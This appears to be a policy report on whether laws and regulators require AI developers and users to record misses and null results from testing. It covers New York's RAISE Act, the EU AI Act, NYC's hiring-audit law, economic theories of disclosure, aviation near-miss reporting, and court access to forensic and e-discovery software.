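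New York nearly required large AI developers to keep detailed test records. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made them record the specific tests and results used in any assessment of a model, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing. They would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The duty would have covered tests that found no problems, though a company could have argued that it had not "used" a run it abandoned.

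The duty was still in the act when the governor signed it, the National Law Review reports. But the governor had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the dates: the governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original text and replaced it with one very similar to California's, without the duty to record tests. (The original was due to take effect 90 days after signing, so that duty may have been law for about a week in March.)

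The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate their most advanced models in New York. This is a strong condition, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts rather than its tests. A new state office can add reporting requirements, so it could restore part of what the amendment removed.

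The US government has published much less. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government has in practice created a licensing system. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). The public therefore can't tell whether the testers keep their null results, or whether a missing record would delay a release.

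The EU requires the most from developers. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a way to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) notes, but a company that doesn't follow it must still comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects regulators to assume that a company following the code complies with the Act, though the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

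The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models. A developer that follows it must send a report on each one to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The developer publishes a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Rules for organisations that use AI

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants, sort emergency calls or search for faces. These systems must be able to log events automatically. Suppliers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and regulators can ask to see them. A good log would show what the system rejected. The log can't identify misses itself, but an auditor could look for them in a sample of the rejected items.

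Suppliers must also monitor how their systems perform after sale. This could include estimating recall, but the Act doesn't require it. They must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but a miss counts only if it leads to serious harm. For example, a supplier would have to report that its AI system failed to recognise a heart attack in an emergency call if the caller died. It wouldn't have to report another 50 missed heart attacks if a human operator caught every one, although those cases would be much better evidence of the system's recall.

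These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of applicants that the tool selects from each sex and racial group, and compares it with the share for the most-selected group. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and keep it online for at least six months after last using the tool.

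In hiring, a miss is a suitable applicant whom the tool rejects, and the audit doesn't measure how many suitable applicants the tool rejects. A tool that selects 20% of men and 20% of women gets a perfect score on the audit's measure of sex bias, even if it rejects 60% of the suitable applicants of each sex.

Few employers appear to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human decisions and lets employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. A job applicant can't tell whether an employer with no audit online is ignoring the law or doesn't use such a tool.

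The city has also missed possible violations. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The US National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, sent agencies a memo dated 21 August 2026 on which AI material counts as a government record (Government Executive, 2026). According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using AI does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt or an answer generally becomes one if the agency saves it and uses it for official business. Query results that nobody acts on are probably not records, and agencies can delete them without the Archives' approval. The same goes for an automatic log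 of employees' queries, unless the agency uses it for official business such as an investigation.

Failed queries are therefore especially easy to lose. An official might ask an AI system ten times for evidence that a contractor overcharged the government and find some only on the last attempt. The tenth answer becomes a record when the official saves it and cites it in a memo. The first nine answers probably don't become records, though the contractor's lawyer would want to see them. If all ten queries had failed and the official had closed the case for that reason, there would be a stronger argument for treating the answers as records, because a decision relied on them.

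Keeping failed queries is clearly useful when an agency searches for records under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone can request federal records under the Act, and an agency that finds none may have to defend its search in court. In its guidance, the National Archives suggests that an agency might require staff to keep the prompts they used to direct an AI search in each case file, but it leaves the decision to each agency. A paper published by Sunshine Week, an open-government campaign, proposes recording the search terms, every records system searched and the number of records found.

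### The rules compared

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must anyone record misses or null results? | How long? | Who sees them? | What if they are absent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | All evaluation results relevant to major risks; no mention of abandoned runs | 10 years after the model goes on the market | AI Office; public may get a summary | Developer may struggle to show that it complies with the AI Act |
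| California's SB 53 | In force | Summary of results only | 5 years, for redacted information only | Public sees the summary | Up to $1 million if the summary is missing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Summary of results only | 5 years, for redacted information only | Public sees the summary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the summary is missing |
| US voluntary testing framework | Details not public by early November | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
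| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs and test records; no estimate of misses | Logs 6 months, test records 10 years | Regulators, on request | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | Selection rates by group; no misses | 6 months after last use | Public | Employer may not use the tool; fines of up to $1,500 per violation |
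| National Archives guidance | Issued August 2026 | Usually only if the agency uses them | Varies; agencies can destroy some records as soon as they no longer need them | The agency; others through records requests | Guidance sets no penalty |

Lawmakers have paid more attention to null results than to misses. Developers must report clean safety tests in some form in California and the EU, and soon in New York, but no rule in the table requires anyone to estimate recall. The "near misses" in the European Commission's code are occasions when a serious incident could have happened but didn't, not problems that a test failed to find. None of these rules bars people from acting on a finding when the record of failed searches is missing.

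### The provisions that come closest

The EU code imposes the strongest duty now in use. A developer's report to the AI Office must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", which covers clean results as well as alarming ones. The developer must also describe how it ran and scored the tests, how much elicitation it did, and how the scores compare across versions of the model. A regulator with this information can judge whether a null result came from a serious test or a weak one.

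However, the developer decides which evaluations are relevant, and the code doesn't mention runs that crashed or that staff abandoned. It does address the way software bugs and refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, by requiring developers to give evaluators the resources to find and fix these problems. It doesn't require developers to report how often the problems occurred. Leaving out a broken run is harmless if the evaluators fixed the test and ran it again, but a developer could also call an alarming run broken and repeat the test until it got a reassuring result.

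As a partial safeguard against this, the code requires developers to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 5% of the runs had gone wrong, five samples would include at least one of them only about 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and 60 samples would include a faulty run about 95% of the time. But the developer draws the samples, and it could leave out crashed runs on the grounds that they produced no output.

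For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require the supplier's technical documentation to include its test logs and all its test reports, dated and signed, and the supplier must keep them for ten years. Read literally, "test logs" would include failed runs, though the Act doesn't state this. Only regulators can demand the documentation, so a hospital or an employer choosing between two systems would have no right to see it.

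The Act is most specific about police face searches. When the police search recorded images for a face, they must document each use of the system in the case file. The file should therefore include searches that found no match, which Maryland's statute does not clearly require. The system's log must also show when each search took place, which database it used and who checked the results.

The log has to include the submitted picture only if the search led to a match. In Arteaga's case, such a log would have shown that the first search failed, but not how blurred the picture was. Privacy is a good reason not to keep pictures of people who matched nothing. The police could instead record the picture's resolution and a quality score, which would preserve much of its value as evidence without keeping an image of anyone's face.

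The Act requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt the police where they consider this disproportionate. Neither person has to see the searches that found nothing.

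## How a duty to disclose misses changes behaviour

None of the laws compared above requires anyone to estimate what an AI system missed. That would matter less if companies volunteered the estimate to win customers, and a well-known argument in economics implies that they would. There is also an argument that a legal duty could backfire, because a company that has to publish its failures may prefer not to look for them.

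### Why silence should be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, but the buyer doesn't. The seller may keep quiet but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty.

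Suppose five companies sell AI code scanners with a recall of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it, while buyers know only the range. If all five keep quiet, buyers will expect the average, 50%, of each. The best company therefore gains by publishing its 90%. The average of the other four is 40%, so the company with 70% publishes too. That leaves an average of 30%, which gives the company with 50% a reason to publish, and then the company with 30% does the same. Only the worst scanner's figure is left unpublished, and buyers can infer that it is 10%.

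Economists call this process *unravelling*. Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year, and Grossman showed that it works even with only one seller. If unravelling worked for AI, a law against false statements would make a duty to disclose misses unnecessary.

Grossman also considers qualities that are too costly to describe or check, for which a guarantee can replace disclosure. A company that promised to pay for every serious flaw its scanner missed would lose money if the scanner's recall were low, so refusing to offer the guarantee would suggest low recall. But the two sides would have to agree on whether each flaw was already in the code when the scan ran, which was unclear for many of the flaws in curl.

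*Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), lists several conditions that unravelling requires. Sellers must know their own quality and be able to disclose it for free. Buyers must all care about the same single measure of quality, notice when a seller says nothing, and draw the right conclusion from the silence. If disclosure costs money, only sellers above a certain quality will pay for it. Dranove and Jin observe that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings, while average ones keep quiet.

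Even a company with a good result may hold it back. If it publishes its recall rate this year, customers will expect the figure next year too, and the company will have to explain any drop. AI developers release new models every few months, so they would face this problem often.

### When buyers don't know whether anyone looked

The apple seller can't plausibly claim not to know what is in the box, but a company may not know how much its AI system misses. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that companies can then stay silent about bad results, because outsiders can't tell a company that is withholding a bad result from one that has no result.

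Suppose half of all scanner companies have measured their recall, and buyers can't tell which half. Recall is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so unmeasured scanners average 50%. A company that measured its recall at 30% would rather say nothing and be mistaken for one that hasn't measured. Buyers allow for this by expecting less from silent companies, but only down to about 41%. At that point, every company that measured less than 41% hides its figure, and the silent companies, measured and unmeasured together, average 41%. Buyers are therefore right about the average silent company, but they can't tell which silent companies sell bad scanners.

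If 90% of the companies had measured their recall, buyers would expect a recall of only 24% from a company that published no figure, so a company that measured 30% would now publish its result. Buyers therefore benefit from knowing whether a company has tested its system, even if they never see the result.

A company will find it hard to prove that it hasn't run a test. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that a private auditor can't certify that a company lacks information, whereas the state can demand documents and question staff under oath.

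### When buyers are too trusting

Buyers may also fail to think through what silence means. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this with 324 people, mostly students, who played a game for money. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed.

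If everyone reasoned like Grossman's buyers, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender reported nothing. In practice, senders reported about 95% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s. They benefited from hiding the rest, because receivers who got no feedback guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average when a sender reported nothing. In another version with numbers up to ten, receivers guessed 3.4 on average when a sender reported nothing, although the hidden numbers averaged 2.6.

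When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payments by ten for one more decision, receivers still lost about the same share of what they could have earned. Letting people play both roles didn't solve the problem either, as many players who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders were still too trusting as receivers.

Only quick, repeated feedback reduced the receivers' tendency to guess too high. In one group, players learned the true number after every round, and by the last 15 rounds the receivers had almost stopped guessing too high. Showing players a summary of how often senders had reported each number did not have this effect.

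This is discouraging for AI because buyers get very little feedback about misses. Someone who buys a code scanner may learn about a missed flaw years later, or never. However, specialist buyers at a hospital or bank may be more suspicious than students in a laboratory, and Jin and colleagues caution that the size of the effect may not carry over to real markets.

Jin and colleagues cite research showing that hiding happens in real markets too. Business schools are less likely to display their rankings when they rank low, and film studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics until release, which filmgoers don't fully allow for.

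The Evaluation Cards study found that AI developers also leave a lot out, including basic test settings. This is the opposite of unravelling, but the study couldn't show whether buyers were too trusting, didn't know which tests had been run, or didn't care about the settings. No experiment seems to have tested how buyers of AI systems interpret missing results.

### Why a duty may discourage testing

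If a company's silence doesn't reveal that it has something to hide, the obvious remedy is to require disclosure. The main objection is that companies will then look less hard for problems. Dranove and Jin trace this objection to Matthews and Postlewaite in 1985 and Shavell in 1994, and give the example of a drug company that limits its research on side effects because it would have to publish whatever it found.

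A duty to disclose test results can give a company a reason not to test. Suppose a sale is worth 10 to a company and a test costs 1. The product has an 80% chance of being sound, and buyers will accept anything with at least a 70% chance. The law requires the company to disclose any test result but doesn't require it to test. If the company doesn't test, buyers accept the product and it earns 10. If it tests, it makes the sale only when the product is sound, so it earns 8 on average, or 7 after paying for the test.

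This example doesn't show that the duty stops the company from testing. Without the duty, the company could test and keep quiet about the result, but it would earn 9, less than the 10 it earns by not testing. But companies often have their own reasons to test. Suppose its engineers would learn something worth 2 for the next version. Testing would then earn 11 without the duty and 9 with it, so the company would test only without the duty.

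| Situation | No test | Test | Test that also teaches engineers something worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty; buyers accept untested products | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Duty to disclose; buyers accept untested products | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Duty to disclose; buyers refuse untested products | 0 | 7 | 9 |

A company can lose money by testing even when the test is cheap, as AI tests often are. If the test were free, the company in the second row would still earn 10 without it and 8 with it, because most of the loss comes from the risk of a bad result.

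The last row is different because a company that doesn't test sells nothing. A reliance condition would have this effect, since nobody could act on the system's findings without a record that includes an estimate of its misses. Drug companies similarly have to show the Food and Drug Administration their failed trials, but they still run trials because they can't sell a new drug without them.

Refusing untested products also has a drawback. If the test cost 9 instead of 1, a company that tested would lose 1 on average, so it would withdraw the product, even though buyers would have been content with it untested. A volunteer who maintains a free code scanner could easily be in this position.

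Polinsky and Shavell worked out a fuller version of the argument, in which companies face different testing costs and buyers pay more for safer products. A company gains more from testing when disclosure is voluntary, because it can hide a bad result and because buyers will suspect it of hiding something if it doesn't test. More companies therefore test. Some discover that their products are safer than people thought and publish the results, so people who would have wrongly avoided those products buy them. But the bad results stay hidden. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society overall, but they couldn't find a simple way to tell which is better in a given market.

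Economists disagree about how seriously to take the objection that a duty to disclose discourages people from investigating. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) is often cited in support of the objection, but it concludes that sellers should have to disclose, because people spend too much on finding things out when disclosure is voluntary. It supports silence only for buyers, who may need that advantage as a reward for investigating. The later *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that a duty to disclose no longer gives the best result if owners know more than buyers even before investigating. AI developers usually know more than buyers before they test a model. An engineer who suspects that a model is good at writing malware has more reason than an outsider to avoid the test that would confirm it.

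All of this is theory, because nobody appears to have measured whether AI developers test less when they have to publish the results. Comparing testing before and after California's SB 53 took effect would be useful, but outsiders couldn't see a drop because the law doesn't require developers to disclose how many tests they run.

### Choosing an easier test

A company that can't avoid testing may still choose a test it expects to pass. In the example above, suppose buyers insist on a test but don't ask how good it is. The company earns 7 with a perfect test. If the test catches only half of the unsound products, 90% of all products get through and the company earns 8. If the test catches nothing, the company earns 9. A rule that requires a test but not an estimate of what it misses therefore rewards the company for choosing the worst test.

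Theory also suggests that sellers will prefer tests that reveal little. According to *Test Design*, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. A developer that announces only that its model passed a safety test fits this pattern.

Regulators can specify the test themselves, but companies may then run only that test. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for anyone heavier, and that mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is poisonous. An AI developer that had to report its recall on a fixed set of planted faults would have the same reason to ignore other faults, and could also train its model on the set.

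Another way to improve a score is to avoid hard cases. Dranove and Jin describe research suggesting that published hospital ratings encouraged hospitals to turn away the sickest patients. A police force that had to publish the recall of its face search could configure the software to reject blurred pictures. Its recorded misses would fall because difficult searches would count as failed queries, but it would identify no more suspects. Counting rejected pictures alongside misses would expose this.

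### The penalty on honest reporters

Suppose one company plants 100 faults in a program and announces that its scanner missed 40 of them. A rival announces that its scanner found 70 real faults and says nothing about misses. The rival's scanner might have found only 30% of the faults present, but many buyers will notice that the first company has admitted to 40 failures and the rival to none.

If buyers react like this, neither company will want to disclose. Suppose the two compete for a market worth 10. They get 5 each if both disclose or both keep quiet, but if only one discloses, it gets 3 and its rival gets 7. Each company earns more by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. If the law makes both disclose, they still get 5 each, but buyers can compare the scanners. An honest company could therefore welcome a legal duty to disclose, even though it wouldn't disclose alone.

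The duty works only if it covers all the serious competitors. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, so they can compete with large ones without publishing the same kinds of failures.

Research has the same problem. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that scientists should disclose how many analyses they tried. If the extra analyses don't weaken the result, disclosing them does the author almost no harm, and if they do, hiding them misleads the reader. But they accept that an author who gives an honest count may do worse in peer review than a competitor who doesn't. They want editorial policies that don't treat disclosure as a weakness. They also want an auditable record of the analyses and of how the author chose among them, because a single count is easy to dispute and should be read only as a minimum.

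They don't measure how large the penalty is, and it may be smaller than researchers fear. Researchers never wrote up most of the null results in the archive of American survey experiments described earlier, so more of them may have gone unpublished because of fear of rejection than because of rejection itself.

The evidence from AI is only anecdotal. When OpenAI disclosed how many mathematical problems it had posed to its model, anyone could work out how often the model had failed. A competitor that published only its successes would not have revealed its failure rate. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI lost any customers or respect because of the disclosure.

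Registering a test before running it also reduces the penalty for reporting a failure. If several companies register the same test, a missing result is as visible as a bad one, so a company gains less by withholding its result. Journals that accept studies before the results are known reduce the penalty further, because a failure doesn't affect whether the study is accepted.

Large buyers could do something similar without a new law. A hospital choosing an AI system could give every supplier the same scans to read, and treat any supplier that didn't report its misses as having found nothing. Its staff would then not have to work out what a supplier's silence meant, which the players in the experiment found hard. The hospital would need to choose the scans itself, because otherwise a careful supplier that tested itself on difficult scans would look worse than a careless one that used easy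 scans.

### Protecting people who report

Within a company, individual employees usually notice a miss first, and they may fear punishment for reporting it. Aviation has dealt with this by offering protection to employees who report misses.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn those at other airlines.

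Since 1976 American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names from the reports. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a fine or a suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

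The system is good at revealing kinds of problem that nobody had thought of but, as NASA warns users, it can't show how common they are. The number of genuine reports gives only the minimum number of cases. Suppose pilots make a certain mistake 1,000 times a year and report 10% of them, giving 100 reports. If a safety campaign halves the mistakes but persuades pilots to report 40% of them, the number of reports doubles to 200. Someone who judged by the reports would think flying had become more dangerous.

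Automatic records measure frequency much better than voluntary reports do. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, investigators went through flight data from October 2021 to December 2024. They counted 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner had been less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically, during about 944,000 airline take-offs and landings. Voluntary reports could not have produced that rate. But the authorities already had the data before the collision, and it happened anyway.

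An AI company could let staff report surprising misses, such as a scanner ignoring every file with a Japanese name, in confidence, and use logs and random samples to estimate recall. If the company had only the confidential reports, it would be a mistake to calculate recall from them, and a worse one to reward managers for reducing the number of reports.

SB 53 protects developers from publicity by keeping their incident reports out of public records, but it does not offer aviation's promise of leniency to the individual who made the mistake. No one has tested whether such a promise would lead AI engineers to report more misses.

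### Liability and the advice not to write things down

Companies also worry about lawsuits. Under a *negligence* rule, a company pays for harm only if it took too little care, and what it knew about a danger is often important evidence. Suppose an engineer writes in a memo that a medical AI system misses a third of small tumours, and the company sells the system without a warning. A patient whose tumour it missed will want to use that memo as evidence. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise engineers to discuss such findings by phone, or to send them only to the legal department, where they may be confidential.

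In August 2024 the federal judge in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search engine criticised how far the company had gone to avoid creating a paper trail. For years Google had deleted employees' chats after 24 hours by default, and it had taught staff which words to avoid in writing. The case concerned competition, not tests of AI models, so it shows only that a company that develops AI has behaved this way. The Post Office affair is closer to the problem of unrecorded misses, because staff there had been told, in effect, that they wouldn't have to disclose what they didn't minute.

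The threat of lawsuits can also lead companies to publish less good news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds this effect in a model where investors can sue companies for hiding bad news. One explanation may be that when companies usually reveal bad news, investors take silence as a good sign, so a company with good news has less need to announce it. Grossman's buyers would take the same silence as a bad sign. Marinovic and Varas still find that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors. But their result is about information that companies already have, and a company that never tested for misses would have none to disclose.

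In theory, *strict liability* could remove much of the problem. Under this rule, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that buyers then don't need to know how risky the product is, because they will be fully compensated. A bad test result doesn't reduce sales, so a duty to disclose doesn't discourage testing. The company still benefits from testing, because it can set a price that covers the harm it will pay for. Under negligence, companies in the model take just enough care to avoid paying, so the problem remains.

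The result depends on full compensation, which is often impossible. Money can't compensate someone who dies of a missed cancer, and no company could pay for the worst disasters that people fear from AI. Many victims will also never find out that the system missed something.

Buyers who will be compensated for harm may still need to know about misses, because they can take precautions. A hospital that knows its sepsis alarm misses 40% of cases can tell nurses to keep checking patients who haven't set it off. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a strictly liable company may then want to disclose even bad results, provided that customers who fail to take reasonable precautions lose their right to compensation. The company pays for any harm and loses sales if precautions make the product more trouble to use. It therefore wants customers to know the real risk, so that they take only the precautions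 that are worth the trouble.

Another approach is to protect some records from use in court. Under a 2005 American law, hospitals can send their analyses of medical errors to specialist safety organisations. Patients who sue generally can't use those analyses as evidence, but they can still use their own medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer's analysis of why a system missed something, while leaving the logs and test results open to anyone with a legal right to them. Injured people would lose some useful evidence, but without the protection the engineer might never write the analysis.

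## Who can test the record, and how tampering is detected

Legal protection may encourage an engineer to record a system's misses honestly, but the company still decides what goes into the log and benefits if it shows few misses. Usually nobody else checks. In Reuel and colleagues' database of AI test results, 98.2% of the combinations of model and test had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Different settings may explain many of these gaps, but someone who sees a single score can't tell whether a second tester would have confirmed it.

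### What each level of access reveals

Suppose a police force tests its face search on 1,000 pictures of people in the database and publishes a summary that gives a recall of 95%. An outsider with only the summary can do little more than check the arithmetic.

The raw log might show that the software rejected 200 of the pictures as too blurred and found the right person in 760 of the other 800. The 95% figure would then be correct for the completed searches, but the system would have identified only 76% of the people. The log could also show that the force ran the test four times and published the best result, if it logged all four.

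An outsider who can run new searches doesn't have to rely on the pictures the police chose. In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, filed for three civil liberties groups in the Arteaga case, Frascella, Wiener and colleagues complain that US government tests of face recognition did not regularly include the blurred or badly lit stills that police often submit. They also describe how New York police could edit a picture before searching, for example by pasting in another person's eyes. A tester could search with both the original and the edited picture and see whether the candidates differ.

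The code and settings can reveal a rule that tests would seldom trigger, or a minimum score that hides weak matches. The brief overstates what source code would show when it argues that nobody can know how a face search reaches its conclusions without it. Modern face recognition software learns to compare faces from examples, and it stores what it learned as a huge set of numbers that people can't read like instructions. Language models also store what they learn this way. Being able to run new queries on these systems is usually more useful than having their code, though reading the code can be the quickest way to find a fault in software whose rules a programmer wrote by hand.

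*Adversarial access* means that someone with an opposing interest can inspect the record and test the system. This matters because a tester hired by the police force may stop looking once the system passes, while a defence expert has reason to keep looking.

### The hidden step in New York's DNA software

Crime scene samples often contain DNA from several people. New York City's medical examiner developed a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to estimate how likely it was that a suspect's DNA was in such a mixture. The office used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 to 2017, according to ProPublica. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) recounts that defence teams spent more than five years asking to have experts review the program. They failed even when they offered to accept a *protective order*, a court order that lets people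 see confidential material but limits what they can do with it.

In July 2016 federal judge Valerie Caproni ruled that FST's source code was relevant to whether the court should admit its results, as the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports. Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, then read the code and found a function that discarded data in certain circumstances. This contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony, in journals and at conferences, according to *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*.

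Discarding data can make a big difference because these programs compare two explanations at several places on the DNA and multiply the results. Suppose the data at one place are 20 times as likely if the suspect contributed to the sample as if they did not, ten times as likely at a second place, and only 0.05 times at a third. The combined figure is 20 × 10 × 0.05, or 10. If the program drops the third place, the figure rises to 200, and the jury never learns about the evidence in the suspect's favour.

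Matthews and colleagues measured the effect on samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The hidden function activated in 104 of the 439 samples (23.7%) and skewed the results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. If the same share applied to casework, the function would have activated in about 320 of the 1,350 cases. But casework samples may differ from the validation samples, and a changed figure doesn't always change a verdict, so 320 is not an estimate of wrongful convictions.

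The laboratory modified FST after that validation study (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019, *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)*). Even a complete and accurate log of the study would therefore have described a different program from the one used in court. A useful test record has to identify the exact version and settings tested, so that an outsider can check whether they match the system people rely on.

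### State v. Pickett

In 2021 New Jersey's Appellate Division applied the lesson of FST to TrueAllele, a DNA program that prosecutors wanted to use against Corey Pickett. Its maker, Cybergenetics, had offered to let the defence's expert read the source code and take handwritten notes, but not run the program, according to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2020). CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Pickett* reports an estimate by Mark Perlin, the company's founder, that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to get through the code, which implies roughly 170,000 lines. That length is a good reason to let the expert run the program and search the code by computer instead of relying on handwritten notes.

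The court decided that Pickett's expert should have the code under a protective order. Without the code, according to the opinion published by the New Jersey Courts, Pickett would be "blindly accepting the company's assertions as to its reliability". The court also wanted the order to deter leaks. Criminal Legal News lists possible penalties including suspension of a professional licence and prosecution for contempt.

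The state objected that errors in other programs were not evidence of errors in TrueAllele. The maker of one of those programs, STRmix (2021), also complained that briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. Neither objection bears on the court's ruling, which was only that the defense should be able to examine TrueAllele, not that the program was unreliable.

In *Pickett*, the defence had to show a particular need for the source code, and the code bore on a hearing about whether to admit the software's results, so the ruling doesn't give every defendant a right to source code. Trade-secret lawyers writing in Crowell Trade Secrets Trends (2021) expected its effect to be limited for that reason. In the later dispute over the face search in *Miles*, NJSACOP, the state's association of police chiefs, argued that *Pickett* applied only to software that prosecutors wanted to use at trial.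 The state's highest court left source code out of what prosecutors must disclose in that case.

### The LinkedIn ruling

Civil courts are more reluctant to let one side inspect how the other searches its own files. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers allege that LinkedIn monopolised its market. In May 2026 the company disclosed that it would run 25 keyword searches on employees' files, then let aiR, the AI tool from the Redgrave test, make the final decisions about which of the resulting 204,444 documents were relevant. People would check samples from each category of decision. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the samples.

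On 30 June Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs' request. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) describe her two grounds in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*. First, the parties' order on electronic documents required them only to disclose that they would use such technology, and LinkedIn had done so. Second, she treated the request as "discovery on discovery", an attempt to investigate the other side's search instead of the facts of the case. Quoting an earlier decision, she wrote that this is "rarely proportional to the needs of a case" and requires a specific deficiency, not speculation. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents.

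Critics consider this circular. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* observes that only LinkedIn holds the data needed to measure elusion, yet the plaintiffs have to find a gap in what LinkedIn hands over before they can see the measurement, which is the best evidence of misses.

The plaintiffs do have some ways to find missing documents. They might receive a reply without the email it answers, or find that another company has a message LinkedIn should have produced. They can also propose better search terms, as English defendants may soon be able to do. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery* (2026) notes that the judge ordered the two sides to discuss the keywords and allowed the plaintiffs to return if they couldn't agree. But these methods work only when something points to the missing documents. If the AI misunderstood a whole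 topic and rejected every email about it, the plaintiffs might see no sign that anything was missing.

Cost was a more convincing reason for refusing another of the plaintiffs' requests, which was for LinkedIn to run aiR on all the files of 19 employees without first using keywords. The files of two employees alone came to about 800 gigabytes. An elusion estimate is much cheaper. A lawyer who reads 50 documents an hour would need about 48 hours to read a sample of 2,400, and LinkedIn was already planning to have people check samples. The larger expense would probably be arguing about the result, as Deal Genius and O2COOL did before their special master. It is reasonable for a judge to want to prevent such arguments, but a judge could also order the estimate and forbid further requests unless the result was alarming.

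Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026), in *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools*, defend the judge's restraint as "confidence in the workflow as a whole". The plaintiffs had no figures to test whether that confidence was justified. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) argues that AI is just another engine in a familiar process and needs no separate rules. This is a good reason to treat AI and older methods alike, but requiring elusion estimates from both would also treat them alike.

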